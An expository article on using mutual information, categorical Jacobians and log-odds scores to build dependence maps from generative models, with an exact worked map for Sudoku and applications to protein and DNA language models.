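# Measuring pairwise dependence between a generative model's outputs to find which structural rules it has learned

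## What does it mean for two outputs of a model to depend on each other?

A generative model is a program that learns from many examples and then produces new ones of the same kind, such as sentences, protein sequences or completed Sudoku grids. These examples often follow structural rules. No digit repeats in a Sudoku row, an English verb agrees with its subject, and amino acids that touch in a folded protein must be compatible. Nobody writes these rules into the model, and you can't tell from a convincing output which of them it has learned. One way to find out is to measure how much the model's prediction at one position in the output depends on what is at another. Repeating this for every pair of positions gives a table of scores called a dependence map, which researchers can compare with the known rules of the puzzle or the known structure of the protein.

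An output consists of positions: the cells of a Sudoku grid, the places along a protein chain, the places in a sentence. Each position holds one token, which is a digit, an amino acid, or a word or piece of a word. Asadov, Kayumov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Dependency Can a Marginal Rule See?*, use an example with two positions. A text has two blanks in a row, and they should read either "New York" or "Los Angeles", with equal chances. The model's probabilities for one position taken by itself, given whatever is already visible, are the marginal of that position. Here both marginals look like a fair coin: "New" or "Los" in the first blank, "York" or "Angeles" in the second. The joint distribution gives the probability of each whole combination:

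| | York | Angeles | Marginal of first word |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Los | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Marginal of second word | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

Summing the rows and columns of the joint distribution gives the marginals, but the marginals don't determine the joint distribution. A model that paired the words at random would write "New Angeles" or "Los York" half the time. Its table would have 1/4 in each of the four inner cells, but the same totals at the edges.

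### Entropy and mutual information

To put a number on the dependence, one first needs a measure of uncertainty. Information theory uses entropy. For a position X whose tokens x have probabilities p(x), it is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log p(x)

with the sum running over all tokens. Logarithms to base 2 give the answer in bits and natural logarithms give it in nats; 1 nat is 1.443 bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a token that is certain has 0, and a digit that could equally well be any of nine has 3.17 bits. Latham and Roudi (2009), in *Mutual information*, an encyclopedia article, give these numbers a concrete meaning. Someone who knows the probabilities and asks the best possible yes/no questions needs, on average, between H and H + 1 questions to guess the token.

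Mutual information (MI) is the amount by which knowing one position reduces the uncertainty about another. If H(X | Y) stands for the average uncertainty left about X after Y comes to light, and H(X, Y) for the entropy of the pair taken as a unit, then

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y)

The same quantity also has a direct form, which compares each joint probability with the value it would have under independence:

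I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

In the city example, each word has an entropy of 1 bit. The pair also has an entropy of 1 bit, because there are two possible outcomes and they are equally likely. The mutual information is therefore 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit, or 0.693 nats. The direct form gives the same result, since each city contributes ½ log₂(½ ÷ ¼) = ½ bit and the impossible combinations contribute nothing. For the model that pairs words at random, every ratio is 1, so every logarithm is 0 and the mutual information is 0.

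The score can also fall between these extremes. If the model matched the words correctly nine times in ten, the mutual information would be 0.53 bits. It is zero only when the two positions are independent, so it detects every kind of dependence. A correlation coefficient can miss nonlinear relations, and it needs numerical values, which tokens such as "York" and "Angeles" don't naturally have. Mutual information is also symmetric, so the first word carries as much information about the second as the second does about the first.

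The mutual information between two outputs cannot exceed the smaller of their entropies. Suppose the context makes "New York" 99 percent certain. Each word then has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, so their mutual information cannot be higher than that, however strictly the model matches the two words. A low score may mean that the model has not learned a rule, or that the context had already made the outputs nearly certain.

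### Dependence given what is already visible

Models seldom predict into a void. Some cells of the Sudoku are already filled, some words already written. The matching quantity is conditional mutual information, the mutual information of two positions once certain others are known:

I(X; Y | Z) = H(X | Z) − H(X | Y, Z)

This textbook definition, given in Tulsiani's lecture notes *Information and Coding Theory* (2025), averages the score over all the values Z might take. A dependence map usually uses a single value of Z instead. For example, *Neural Estimation of Pairwise Mutual Information in Masked Discrete Sequence Models* (Wang, Sharma and Li, 2026) computes the mutual information between every two empty positions given one particular set of visible tokens, such as one partly filled grid. The same model will therefore give different maps for different grids.

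Two variables can be dependent but become independent once a third is known. Suppose X is a fair coin flip, Y is a copy of X that matches it nine times in ten, and Z is a copy of Y with the same error rate. X and Z agree 82 percent of the time and share 0.32 bits of information. This dependence is indirect, through Y, so once Y is known, X gives no further information about Z, and their conditional mutual information is zero.

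Conditioning can also create dependence. In an example of Tulsiani's, X and Y are independent fair bits, and Z is 0 if they are equal and 1 if they differ. Once Z is known, X determines Y, and their mutual information rises from 0 to 1 bit, the most that two fair bits can share. So a pair that looks independent on an empty grid may become dependent as the grid fills up.

### How models produce their outputs

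All the probabilities above come from the model. Applied to a collection of texts or proteins, the same formulas would measure dependence in the data rather than in the model's outputs. The model's probabilities are easier to obtain for some types of model than for others.

Autoregressive models produce tokens in a fixed order, each given those before it. The paradigm underlies "virtually all production language models", according to *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026). Such a model has an explicit joint distribution, because the probability of a whole sequence is the product of the successive predictions:

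p(x₁, …, x_T) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁)

The model gives "New" a probability of ½ for the first blank. Given "New", it gives "York" a probability of 1 for the second, and the product is the ½ in the table. This product reflects the dependence between the two words because the model conditions its second prediction on the first word.

Masked models learn to fill hidden positions from visible ones. To generate a sequence from scratch, the model starts with every position hidden, predicts tokens for all of them, keeps a few, and repeats until nothing is hidden (Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues, 2026, *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model*). Models that work this way are called masked diffusion models. They suit biological sequences, which are less likely to have a natural left-to-right order, and include ESM3 for proteins, Nucleotide Transformer for DNA and LLaDA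 for text.

One run of a masked model returns a separate list of probabilities, called a marginal, for each hidden position. This is partly because of how the model is trained. The training score is a sum with one term for each hidden token, the logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, and it has no term for pairs of tokens. Suppose half the training texts say "New York" and half say "Los Angeles", and both words are hidden. The first term is best when the model splits its probability evenly between "New" and "Los", and the second when it splits evenly between "York" and "Angeles". *Why mask diffusion does not work* (2025) illustrates the result with a toy dataset of short letter sequences. Given two neighbouring blanks, the trained model returned the right marginals but lost the joint probability of the pair.

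Strictly speaking, a masked model does define a joint distribution over its hidden tokens, as Torroba Hennigen and Kim (2023) note in *Deriving Language Models from Masked Language Models*. This distribution is the product of the marginals, so it treats the hidden tokens as independent given the visible ones. This assumption is false for language, and it causes errors when a model fills several blanks at once. Kuleshov and colleagues give the example of "she sell", where either "she sells" or "they sell" would have been correct.

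However, the model has still learned the connection between the words. If the first blank is filled in with "New", a second run will put nearly all the probability for the second blank on "York". Dependence in a masked model appears as a change in its predictions when a token is filled in, so measuring it takes additional runs. But a masked model supplies far more conditional predictions than are needed to specify one joint distribution, and these can contradict each other, as Young, Chen and You (2023) describe in *Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models*.

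### From a rule to a dependence, and back

The case for reading learned rules off a dependence map runs as follows:

1. A rule forbids certain combinations of tokens at two positions.
2. A model that follows the rule gives those combinations no probability, so its outputs at the two positions depend on each other.
3. The measured map shows dependence at the pairs that the rule links, and little elsewhere.
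4. The model has therefore learned the rule.

Suppose a model follows a rule that forbids token a at one position together with token b at another. If the model gives each token a nonzero probability on its own, the two positions must be dependent. Independence would require p(a, b) = p(a) × p(b), which is greater than zero, but a model that follows the rule has p(a, b) = 0. The mutual information between the positions is therefore positive. If the context has already ruled out a or b, the rule need not make the positions dependent.

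By the same proof, if both tokens have nonzero probability and the true mutual information is zero, the model does not follow the rule at that pair of positions. The argument covers only rules that forbid combinations of two tokens. In Tulsiani's example, the three bits always contain an even number of ones, yet any two of them are independent. Detecting such a rule requires a score for whole sets of positions, such as total correlation.

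Dependence in the map does not prove that the model has learned the rule. One reason is that mutual information does not show which combinations the model favours. A model that always wrote "New Angeles" or "Los York" would have exactly 1 bit of mutual information between the two words, the same as a model that got both cities right, so the map would show the same dependence for both.

Dependence can also be indirect, as with the copied coins. In *DAPD*, a paper on filling several blanks at once, Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2026) treat the hidden tokens as a network of direct links, in which two positions are guaranteed to be independent only if no path connects them. They argue that in natural language, dependence arising solely from indirect paths is negligible. Even if that holds for text, it should not be assumed for a Sudoku, where every cell belongs to a row, a column and a box, and chains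 of constraints link cells across the whole grid.

Broad regularities in the data that have nothing to do with the rule can also make outputs depend on each other. *The Mechanistic Invariance Test* (2026) examined whether DNA models had learned where certain regulatory signals must sit. The probability they gave a sequence rose steadily with its share of the bases A and T (correlations of 0.78 to 0.96), but they did about as well as chance on the test of position. Those scores were for whole sequences, but composition can also produce dependence between pairs of positions. If half of all DNA stretches were 80 percent A or T and the other half 20 percent, with every base otherwise drawn at random, any two hidden positions in a stretch would share about 0.1 bits of information about whether they hold A or T. No rule would link the two positions, but each would give evidence about which kind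 of stretch they are in.

A map is evidence of a learned rule mainly because of its pattern. A broad regularity such as composition would raise the scores of all pairs roughly equally, not mainly the scores of pairs that share a row, column or box of a Sudoku grid. If the high scores fall almost only on those pairs, a learned rule becomes the much more likely explanation. Wang and colleagues reason this way when they conclude from their Sudoku maps that masked models "naturally acquire the rigid constraints of the game". The inference is reasonable, but its strength depends on how well other explanations hold up, and it requires a set of known rules to check the map against.

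### Measuring behaviour and reading the network

Everything so far uses only a model's inputs and outputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, calls this behavioural interpretability, which treats the model as a black box. Mechanistic interpretability instead examines the model's internal computations, including its activations, the numbers that pass between the network's layers as it runs.

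Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, applied the mechanistic approach to Sudoku. They trained an autoregressive model on step-by-step solutions until it solved 97.5 percent of unseen puzzles, then fitted probes, simple classifiers that try to read a given fact from the activations. In the middle layers, probes for whether a digit was already present in a given row, column or box were perfect, whereas probes for the digit in a given cell reached only about 80 percent. To check that the model uses this information, they altered the activations so that a digit appeared to be present already in the row, column and box of the cell about to be filled. In the middle layers, this changed the model's top prediction more than 99 percent of the time.

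A dependence map cannot provide a finding of that kind. Barez and colleagues stress that two models with identical behaviour may carry out very different computations, one robust and the other a brittle shortcut, and their maps would be identical on the inputs tested. But a probe on its own shows only that some information is present in the activations, which is why Kniazev and Fijalkow needed the second experiment. A map is computed from the model's predictions, so any dependence it correctly records does exist between those predictions.

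A single study can use both approaches. Wang and colleagues also trained a small additional network to estimate the whole map from the model's activations, because computing it properly is slow. But they trained that network to reproduce values computed from the model's output probabilities, so the quantity is still behavioural.

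## What would the measurements look like for a model that knew Sudoku perfectly?

Sudoku is a good test case for dependence maps because the correct map can be worked out by hand. A grid has 81 cells, and each of its nine rows, nine columns and nine 3 × 3 boxes must contain every digit from 1 to 9 once. About 6.67 × 10²¹ grids satisfy these rules. Here, a model knows Sudoku perfectly if it produces each valid grid with equal probability and never produces an invalid one. The equal probability matters because a model that always produced the same valid grid would also obey the rules, but its cells would have no entropy, so every score in its map would be zero.

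### One number for each pair of cells

When the grid is empty, the perfect model assigns each digit a probability of 1/9 in every cell, so each cell's entropy is ln 9 = 2.197 nats. The digits are equally likely because swapping two of them throughout a valid grid, say all the 3s with all the 7s, gives another valid grid.

The same symmetry applies to two cells together. There are 81 combinations of digits, nine in which the cells match and 72 in which they differ. All nine matching combinations must have the same probability, and so must all 72 others. If q is the probability that the two cells hold the same digit, then

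p(a, a) = q/9 and p(a, b) = (1 − q)/72 for a ≠ b

Under independence, every combination would have probability 1/81. Putting these values into the direct form of mutual information gives

I(q) = q ln(9q) + (1 − q) ln(9(1 − q)/8)

This is zero when q = 1/9, the rate at which two independent cells would match by chance, and positive for any other value. So the whole map depends only on how often each pair of cells matches.

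### The exact map

Every cell has 20 peers: eight in its row, eight in its column, and four more in its box. Peers never match, so q = 0, the first term vanishes, and

I = ln(9/8) = 0.118 nats

Seeing a peer's digit rules out one of nine equally likely digits, which reduces the cell's entropy from ln 9 to ln 8.

Next come the cells that are not peers but whose box lies in the same band (a row of three boxes) or the same stack (a column of three boxes). Suppose the top left cell of the grid holds a 5. The box to its right also contains exactly one 5, which cannot be in the top row, so it must be in one of the six cells below. Swapping the second and third rows of the grid, or reordering the three columns that run through that box, turns valid grids into valid grids and leaves the top left cell where it was. The six cells are therefore equally likely to hold the 5, and q = 1/6:

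I = (1/6) ln(3/2) + (5/6) ln(15/16) = 0.0676 − 0.0538 = 0.0138 nats

There are two such boxes in the band and two in the stack, with six cells each, which makes 24 cells.

The other four boxes share no row or column with the top left cell. Reordering the rows and columns that run through one of these boxes can move the box's 5 to any of its nine cells without moving the top left cell. So q = 1/9, both logarithms are ln 1, and the mutual information is exactly zero for all 36 cells.

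| Relation between the two cells | Number for each cell | Pairs in the whole grid | Probability of a match | MI in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peers | 20 | 810 | 0 | 0.118 |
| Not peers, same band or stack | 24 | 972 | 1/6 | 0.0138 |
| Neither | 36 | 1,458 | 1/9 | 0 |

A completed grid satisfies all the rules of Sudoku if the two cells in each of the 810 pairs of peers hold different digits. For example, if no two of the nine cells in a row are equal, the row must contain all nine digits. *Scaling Neuro-symbolic Problem Solving* (Defresne, Gambardella and colleagues, 2025) treats Sudoku as 810 "not equal" constraints, each between two cells.

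### Dependence without a rule

No rule links the 972 pairs in the middle row of the table, but they are indirectly dependent, so their mutual information is not zero. The 5 in the top left cell excludes a 5 from the top row of the next box. That box must contain a 5, so the cells in its other two rows become more likely to hold it. These pairs therefore match more often than chance, whereas peers never match.

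With the copied coins, knowing the middle coin removed the indirect dependence. *Masked diffusion as random sequential adsorption* (Baule, 2026) shows that the same holds for any text in which each token depends only on the one before it. In such text, a visible token makes the tokens before it independent of the tokens after it.

Two Sudoku cells that are not peers are connected through more than one other cell. For example, the top left cell and the fourth cell of the second row have six peers in common, and longer routes connect them through the rest of the grid. However, a connecting route does not guarantee dependence. The top left cell and the centre cell of the grid have two peers in common, but on an empty grid the effects of all the routes between them cancel exactly, so the two cells are independent.

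On the empty grid, indirect dependence is easy to tell apart from the rules. Each direct score is more than eight times as high as any indirect one, so any threshold between 0.0138 and 0.118 nats would pick out exactly the 810 rules. But the indirect scores add up to about an eighth of all the mutual information in the map, and counting every nonzero score as a rule would produce 972 rules that do not exist.

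### Maps of partial knowledge

A model may have learned only some of the rules. If it fills each row with the nine digits in random order and ignores the column and box rules, each pair of cells in the same row scores 0.118 nats and every other pair scores zero.

Now suppose the model has learned rows and columns but not boxes, and chooses evenly among all grids that satisfy both. If the top left cell holds a 5, the second row has its 5 in one of the other eight columns, all equally likely. So q = 1/8 for any two cells that share neither a row nor a column, and

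I = (1/8) ln(9/8) + (7/8) ln(63/64) = 0.00094 nats

| Position relative to a given cell | Cells | All rules | Rows only | Rows and columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same row | 8 | 0.118 | 0.118 | 0.118 |
| Same column | 8 | 0.118 | 0 | 0.118 |
| Same box, other row and column | 4 | 0.118 | 0 | 0.00094 |
| Not a peer, same band or stack | 24 | 0.0138 | 0 | 0.00094 |
| All others | 36 | 0 | 0 | 0.00094 |

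The last row of the table shows that learning the box rule lowers the scores of these distant cells from slightly above zero to exactly zero, so a model that learns more rules does not always have more dependence between its cells.

The missing box rule is easy to overlook in a summary. It affects only four of each cell's 20 peers, so the average score over all peers would still be 80 percent of the exact value. It is better to check same-row, same-column and same-box pairs separately.

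Partial knowledge of this kind does occur during training. Wang, Finn and Liu (2026), in *The two clocks and the innovation window*, trained diffusion models on 6 × 6 grids. A model that had to learn only a row rule mastered it in about 1,000 training steps, but when there was also a column rule, valid columns appeared much later than valid rows. Only about 3.5 percent of the 6 × 6 grids with valid rows and columns also have valid blocks. A model that learned only the row and column rules, and sampled uniformly from the grids that satisfy both, would therefore break the block rule in nearly every grid.

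### How clues change the map

All these values are for an empty grid, and visible clues can change them greatly.

Clues can strengthen the direct dependence between peers. If two peers have the same k candidate digits left, and every way of giving them two different candidates is equally likely, their mutual information is ln(k/(k − 1)). This is 0.118 nats for nine candidates, 0.405 for three, and 0.693 for two, because with two candidates either cell determines the other.

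Clues can make indirect dependence as strong as direct dependence. Let A be the first cell of the top row, B the fourth cell of the same row, and C the fourth cell of the fourth row, which is in the same column as B. Suppose the clues fill the rest of the top row and the rest of B's column, and that both lack only 3 and 7. A must differ from B, and B from C, so A and C always match. No clue is a 3 or a 7, so swapping these digits turns any solution into another, and the two possibilities are equally likely. All three pairs therefore score ln 2 = 0.693 nats. No rule links A and C, and their score on an empty grid is zero, but here no threshold could separate them from the two pairs that a rule does link.

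All dependence disappears when the clues allow only one solution, as they do in an ordinary published puzzle. Each cell then has only one possible digit. *Scheduling Thoughts* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the correct distribution for such a puzzle puts all its probability on one grid, which makes it a product of separate distributions for the cells. The conditional mutual information is therefore zero for every pair of cells, whether or not they are peers. This holds however hard the puzzle is for a person, because a perfect model's predictions already account for everything the clues imply.

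The same thing happens when only two cells are empty. If they are in the same row, they are in different columns, and the eight digits already in each column determine the ninth. Similar reasoning applies to two cells in the same column or box. So conditioning on all other positions, the usual remedy for indirect dependence, fails in Sudoku because it removes the direct dependence too.

A model with less knowledge can even show more dependence here. If a grid has two empty cells in one row, the row-only model can determine which two digits are missing but not which goes where, so the dependence between those cells is 0.693 nats, compared with zero for the perfect model.

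On a board with one solution, a map therefore measures the model's remaining uncertainty. The rules shape that uncertainty, because a model that has narrowed two peers down to the same two digits will show dependence between them. Once the model has solved the puzzle, the score falls to zero. The neural-estimation paper by Wang and colleagues shows a partly filled board on which the digit 1 can go in only two cells of the bottom row. Their model's mutual information for those two cells is 0.44 nats, nearly four times the value for peers on an empty grid. If the model had been certain that one of the two cells held the 1, and had given them equal chances, the score would have been at least 0.693 nats. So the model either favoured one cell by at least 84 to 16 or was not certain that the 1 was in one of them. If the board has only one solution, a model that knew Sudoku perfectly would score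 zero.

A fair test of a map on a partly filled board would compare it with the exact values for that board. A computer can find these by listing the solutions if there aren't too many. Comparing the map with the list of peers is not enough, because a perfect model may show no dependence between peers and strong dependence between cells like A and C.

Defresne and colleagues had the same problem in training. A standard method trains a network to predict one cell from the other 80. Once the network has learned the row rule, it always gets that cell right, so training gives it no signal to learn the column and box rules. As they expected, their network learned only some of the rules and failed completely on the test puzzles, where most cells are empty. They solved the problem by ignoring ten randomly chosen cells at each prediction.

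### What the score leaves out

As with the mismatched city names, a high score can come from a model that has the rule backwards. Imagine one that picks a random digit and copies it into every cell of a row. Any two cells in the row then match with certainty, so q = 1 and

I = ln 9 = 2.197 nats

This is the highest score two cells can have, almost 19 times that of the perfect model, but the model that gets it breaks the rule every time. A score of exactly 0.118 nats doesn't prove that a model follows the rule either. I(q) is positive on both sides of q = 1/9, and a model whose two cells matched about 29 percent of the time would also score 0.118.

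A score that is too low is more informative. If each cell is equally likely to hold any digit, the separate entropies of two peers add up to ln 81. A model that never gives them the same digit can produce at most 72 combinations, so their joint entropy is at most ln 72 and their mutual information is at least ln 81 − ln 72 = ln(9/8). Any lower score between peers on an empty grid shows that the model sometimes breaks the rule, provided that its digits are evenly distributed. Even a 1 percent rate of matching digits lowers the mutual information from 0.118 to 0.083 nats if the combinations are otherwise equally likely.

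Finding out what a model has learned about two cells requires looking at the 9 × 9 table of joint probabilities used to compute the score. For peers in the perfect model on an empty grid, this table has zeros on the diagonal, where the digits match, and 1/72 everywhere else. For non-peers in the same band or stack, it has 1/54 on the diagonal and 5/432 everywhere else, so every combination is possible. The copying model's table has 1/9 on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else.

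The zeros distinguish a rule from a tendency, and their positions show which rule it is. Defresne and colleagues designed their network to produce such a table directly, with a penalty for each combination of digits in each pair of cells. For a pair of peers, the correct table has positive penalties on the diagonal, where the two digits match, and zeros elsewhere. After converting the learned penalties into strict prohibitions, they recovered all 810 constraints and no others, which the scores alone could not have established.

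## How is dependence computed from a model that predicts one position at a time?

The exact Sudoku map came from the symmetries of the grid. A trained network offers no such shortcut, and one run of a masked model returns only marginals. But the joint probability of two tokens is the probability of the first multiplied by the probability of the second given the first:

p(x_i = v, x_j = w) = p(x_i = v) × p(x_j = w | x_i = v)

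An ordinary run supplies the first factor. To get the second, one writes v into position i and runs the model again.

### The brute-force calculation

The neural-estimation paper by Wang and colleagues uses this to compute the mutual information between every two hidden positions, given the visible tokens C:

1. Run the model once. This gives the marginal of every hidden position, and from it the entropy H(X_j | C).
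2. Write a token v into one hidden position i, leave the others hidden, and run the model again. Read off the new probabilities at every other hidden position. Do this for every token and every hidden position.
3. Compute the entropy of each new prediction. Average these entropies over the tokens v, weighting each by the probability p(X_i = v | C) from step 1. The result is H(X_j | X_i, C).
4. Subtract: I(X_i; X_j | C) = H(X_j | C) − H(X_j | X_i, C).

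The paper describes step 3 as a sum and leaves the weights implicit, but the definition of conditional entropy requires them.

For two peers on an empty Sudoku grid, a perfect model gives ln 9 in step 1 and ln 8 in step 3, so step 4 gives ln 9 − ln 8 ≈ 0.118 nats.

Each run in step 2 returns predictions for all the other positions at once, so the number of forward passes grows with the number of positions, not the number of pairs. The method needs 1 + N|V| passes, where N is the number of positions and |V| is the number of possible tokens. An empty Sudoku needs 730 passes, and a protein of 100 residues needs 2,001. A text with 100 blanks and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens needs 10,000,001, which would take more than a day at 100 passes a second.

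Leaving out very unlikely tokens barely changes the average entropy, because they have almost no weight in it. If the omitted tokens have a combined probability of ε, the change is at most ε ln |V|, or 0.0115 nats for ε = 0.001 and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. Omitting them greatly reduces the computation when only a few words are plausible in context, but much less when thousands are.

The calculation assumes that all the predictions come from one joint distribution, but Asadov and colleagues point out that they may not. If they don't, the score from i to j can differ from the score from j to i, and either can be negative. A programming error, such as reading predictions at the wrong index, can also produce negative values. The text model LLaDA puts its prediction for a token at that token's own index, while Dream, another masked diffusion model, puts it one index earlier. When Asadov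 and colleagues deliberately read Dream at the wrong index, their median estimates of total correlation were −4.3 and −4.8 bits, although total correlation cannot be negative.

### The categorical Jacobian

The usual score for protein models starts from a real sequence with no positions masked. Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs* to study ESM-2, a masked model of protein sequences. The score uses logits, the raw values that a network computes for each token before turning them into probabilities. The difference between two tokens' logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities.

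First, run the model on the original sequence x and record the logits z at every position. Then replace the token at position i with each possible token a in turn, run the model again, and subtract the original logits:

J[i, a, j, b] = z_j(b), with a at position i − z_j(b), with the original token

This table is the categorical Jacobian. For a protein of 100 residues, it has 100 × 20 × 100 × 20 = 4 million entries, a block of 20 × 20 for each ordered pair of positions. Replacing a residue with itself changes nothing, so a protein of L residues requires 19L + 1 passes (Thorstenson, 2026, *Protein contacts are already in the attention*), or 1,901 for 100 residues.

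A Jacobian normally consists of derivatives, which describe the response to a very small change. Zhang and colleagues found that small changes to the input numbers barely moved ESM-2's output. Larger steps gave more accurate contact maps, and swapping the whole amino acid gave the most accurate ones. They also considered comparing single with double mutations, but that would take far too much computation, since a protein of 100 residues has 1.8 million double mutants.

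Four operations then turn the table into a map with one number per pair. They come from an older method, the Potts model, which researchers fit to an alignment of related proteins. Its logit for amino acid b at position j is a preference h_j(b) plus a coupling e_ij(x_i, b) for every other position i. *Protein Language Models Fail To Capture Contact Predictions Under Invariant Relabeling* (Batra and Keluskar, 2026) describes one procedure that works for both the couplings and the Jacobian.

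Centring subtracts the row mean and the column mean from each entry of a block, then adds back the mean of the whole block, so that every row and column sums to zero. In a Potts model, replacing x_i with a changes the logit for b at position j by e_ij(a, b) − e_ij(x_i, b). The second term is the same for every a, so centring removes it, and the result no longer depends on the original residue x_i. Centring over b removes any constant added to all the logits at a position, which would not affect the probabilities.

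Centring also matters in a Potts model because different sets of couplings can describe the same distribution but give different scores. Part of a coupling may depend on only one of the two residues, and moving that part into the single-position preferences changes no probabilities. *Inferring interaction partners from protein sequences* (2016) argues that couplings should exclude anything these preferences can account for. To avoid this ambiguity, *Improved contact prediction in proteins* (2012) centres the couplings, which makes their overall size as small as possible.

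**Symmetrising** averages J[i, a, j, b] with J[j, b, i, a], because the effect of i on j and the effect of j on i are measured separately. Zhang and colleagues do this before the next operation, whereas Thorstenson does it at the end. The order can matter because effects of opposite sign cancel if the blocks are averaged first, but not if each block has already been reduced to a single positive number.

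The Frobenius norm of a block is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. It measures the total size of the effects but, like mutual information, doesn't show which combinations the model favours.

**Average product correction (APC).** Some positions have high scores with almost every other position. If S_ij is the score of a pair, S_i and S_j are the average scores of its two positions, and S is the average of the whole map, the corrected score is

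S_ij − S_i S_j / S

Suppose the map's average is 2. Two positions with averages of 4 and 3 have an expected score of 6, so if they score 7, subtracting the expected score leaves 1. Two positions that each average 1 have an expected score of 0.5. If they score 3, subtraction leaves 2.5, and they now rank above the first pair.

For alignments, APC was meant "to suppress effects from phylogenetic bias and insufficient sampling", according to *From principal component to direct coupling analysis of coevolution in proteins* (2012). Phylogenetic bias arises because related species inherit many residues together, which makes positions look dependent even if no constraint links them. The case for APC is largely empirical, and *Efficient generative modeling of protein sequences using simple autoregressive models* (2021) adopts it because it improves contact prediction.

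A corrected score of zero means that a pair's raw score equals the value predicted from its two positions' averages, so the positions may still be dependent. On the exact map of an empty Sudoku, every cell has the same average, so APC lowers every score by 0.033 nats. Peers fall to 0.085 and independent cells to −0.033, but the ranking stays the same.

### The log-odds score for DNA

Tomaz da Silva, Karollus and colleagues (2025), in *Nucleotide dependency analysis of genomic language models detects functional elements*, use a simpler score for DNA and RNA. They also start from a complete sequence. They replace the base at a source position i with each of the three alternatives and record how the odds of each base at a target position j change. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p). The dependency score is the largest change, in either direction:

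e_ij = max over a and b of | log₂ [ odds(x_j = b, with a at i) / odds(x_j = b, with the original base at i) ] |

With three substitutions and four possible target bases, the score is the largest of twelve numbers. A score of 1 means that the largest change doubles or halves the odds of a base, and a score of 6 means a 64-fold change. Scoring a sequence of L bases takes 3L + 1 passes through the model. Because e_ij and e_ji can differ, Tomaz da Silva and colleagues use the larger of the two to predict RNA contacts.

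The substitution that gives the largest change also shows what the model has learned about the pair. In a yeast transfer RNA, a T at position 1 pairs with an A at position 72. The largest change was in the odds of a T at position 72 when position 1 was changed to an A. That T would restore the pairing.

### Where the scores disagree

This example uses two pairs of positions, each made up of a source and a target that can hold only A or B. In both pairs, the source currently holds A, and the model predicts the target from the source alone. The model assigns A and B equal probability at the source in the balanced pair, but assigns B a probability near zero at the source in the lopsided pair.

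| | Balanced pair | Lopsided pair |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of B at the source | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| Probability of B at the target if the source is A | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Probability of B at the target if the source is B | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| Mutual information, in nats | 0.368 | 0.0045 |
| Norm of the centred Jacobian block | 2.20 | 4.60 |
| Log-odds score | 6.34 | 13.26 |

In the balanced pair, changing the source to B raises the odds of B at the target from 1/9 to 9, a factor of 81 (log₂ 81 = 6.34). After centring, each of the four entries in the Jacobian block is plus or minus ¼ ln 81, so the block's norm is ½ ln 81 = 2.20. This example omits APC because it needs a whole map.

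Mutual information scores the balanced pair more than 80 times higher than the lopsided pair, while the Jacobian and the log-odds score put the lopsided pair first by a factor of about two. Mutual information weights each source token by its probability, so a large effect that occurs once in a thousand cases contributes very little. The other two scores count every substitution equally, even one to which the model assigns almost no probability.

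The Jacobian and the log-odds score always rank pairs of positions in the same order when there are only two tokens, but they can disagree with the four bases of DNA. Suppose each base at one source position gives a different target base a probability of 70 percent and the other three 10 percent each. At another source position, three bases leave the target uniform and the fourth raises one target base to 94 percent. The log-odds score keeps only the largest effect, so it ranks the second pair higher (5.55 against 4.39). The Jacobian norm adds up the effects of all the substitutions, so it ranks the first pair higher (3.37 against 2.89).

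Counting unlikely substitutions can help when the context makes the source nearly certain, because a substitution can still reveal a rule that mutual information would miss. Log-odds also separate strict rules from tendencies more clearly. Suppose the top left cell of an otherwise empty Sudoku changes from 5 to 3. For a perfect model, the odds of a 5 in a peer rise from zero to a positive number, which gives an infinite score. In a cell of the same band or stack that is not a peer, the odds of a 5 fall from 1/5 to 5/43, which gives a score of 0.78. A real network gives finite scores, but peers should still score clearly higher.

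The disadvantage is that these scores depend on predictions for inputs that training did little to prepare the model for. In the extreme case, the probabilities a score needs are undefined even for a perfect model. If one digit in a completed Sudoku grid changes, no digit in any other single cell can make the grid valid again. A trained network will still return probabilities, but the rules of Sudoku don't determine what they should be.

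The scores also differ in how they treat the other positions. The Jacobian and the log-odds score keep them all visible, which removes much of the indirect dependence, as knowing the middle coin did for the copied coins. The brute-force calculation does not reveal the other hidden positions, so its map includes indirect dependence. One could instead hide only two positions at a time, but each pair would then need its own 21 passes, for a total of 103,950 passes for a protein of 100 residues.

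### Hiding the source instead of replacing it

Another method, which takes less compute, is to hide the source token and compare the new prediction with the original one. This takes one pass per position, plus one for the original sequence. On yeast transfer RNAs, Tomaz da Silva and colleagues found that both this method and a score based on derivatives predicted contacts less well than substitution did.

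The lopsided pair shows why this can happen. When the source is hidden, the model infers from the context that the source is almost certainly A, and the probability of B at the target rises only from 0.01 to 0.011. The log-odds score drops from 13.26 to 0.14. The balanced pair's score drops only by half, to 3.17. Hiding the source therefore gives the same ranking as mutual information, and it also misses dependence involving tokens that the context already determines.

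### Models that read in one direction

In an autoregressive model, a substitution at position 10 can change the predictions from position 11 onwards but not those for positions 1 to 9, so half of the map is empty. Thorstenson notes that symmetrising the map fills the empty half without changing the ranking of the pairs, because it halves every score.

Limited context is a bigger problem. The prediction for position 50 uses only positions 1 to 49, so the score cannot reflect anything later in the sequence. Computing the mutual information between two positions also requires averaging over many possible ways to fill the gap if the tokens between them are unknown.

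DNA offers a partial solution because its two strands carry the same information in opposite directions. Tomaz da Silva and colleagues also ran Evo, an autoregressive DNA model, on the reverse strand to fill in the other half of the map. Each run still showed spurious patterns at the start of a gene, probably because the model could not recognise the gene before reading enough of it. They reduced these patterns by taking the larger of the two scores for each pair, but think autoregressive models may need a better measure.

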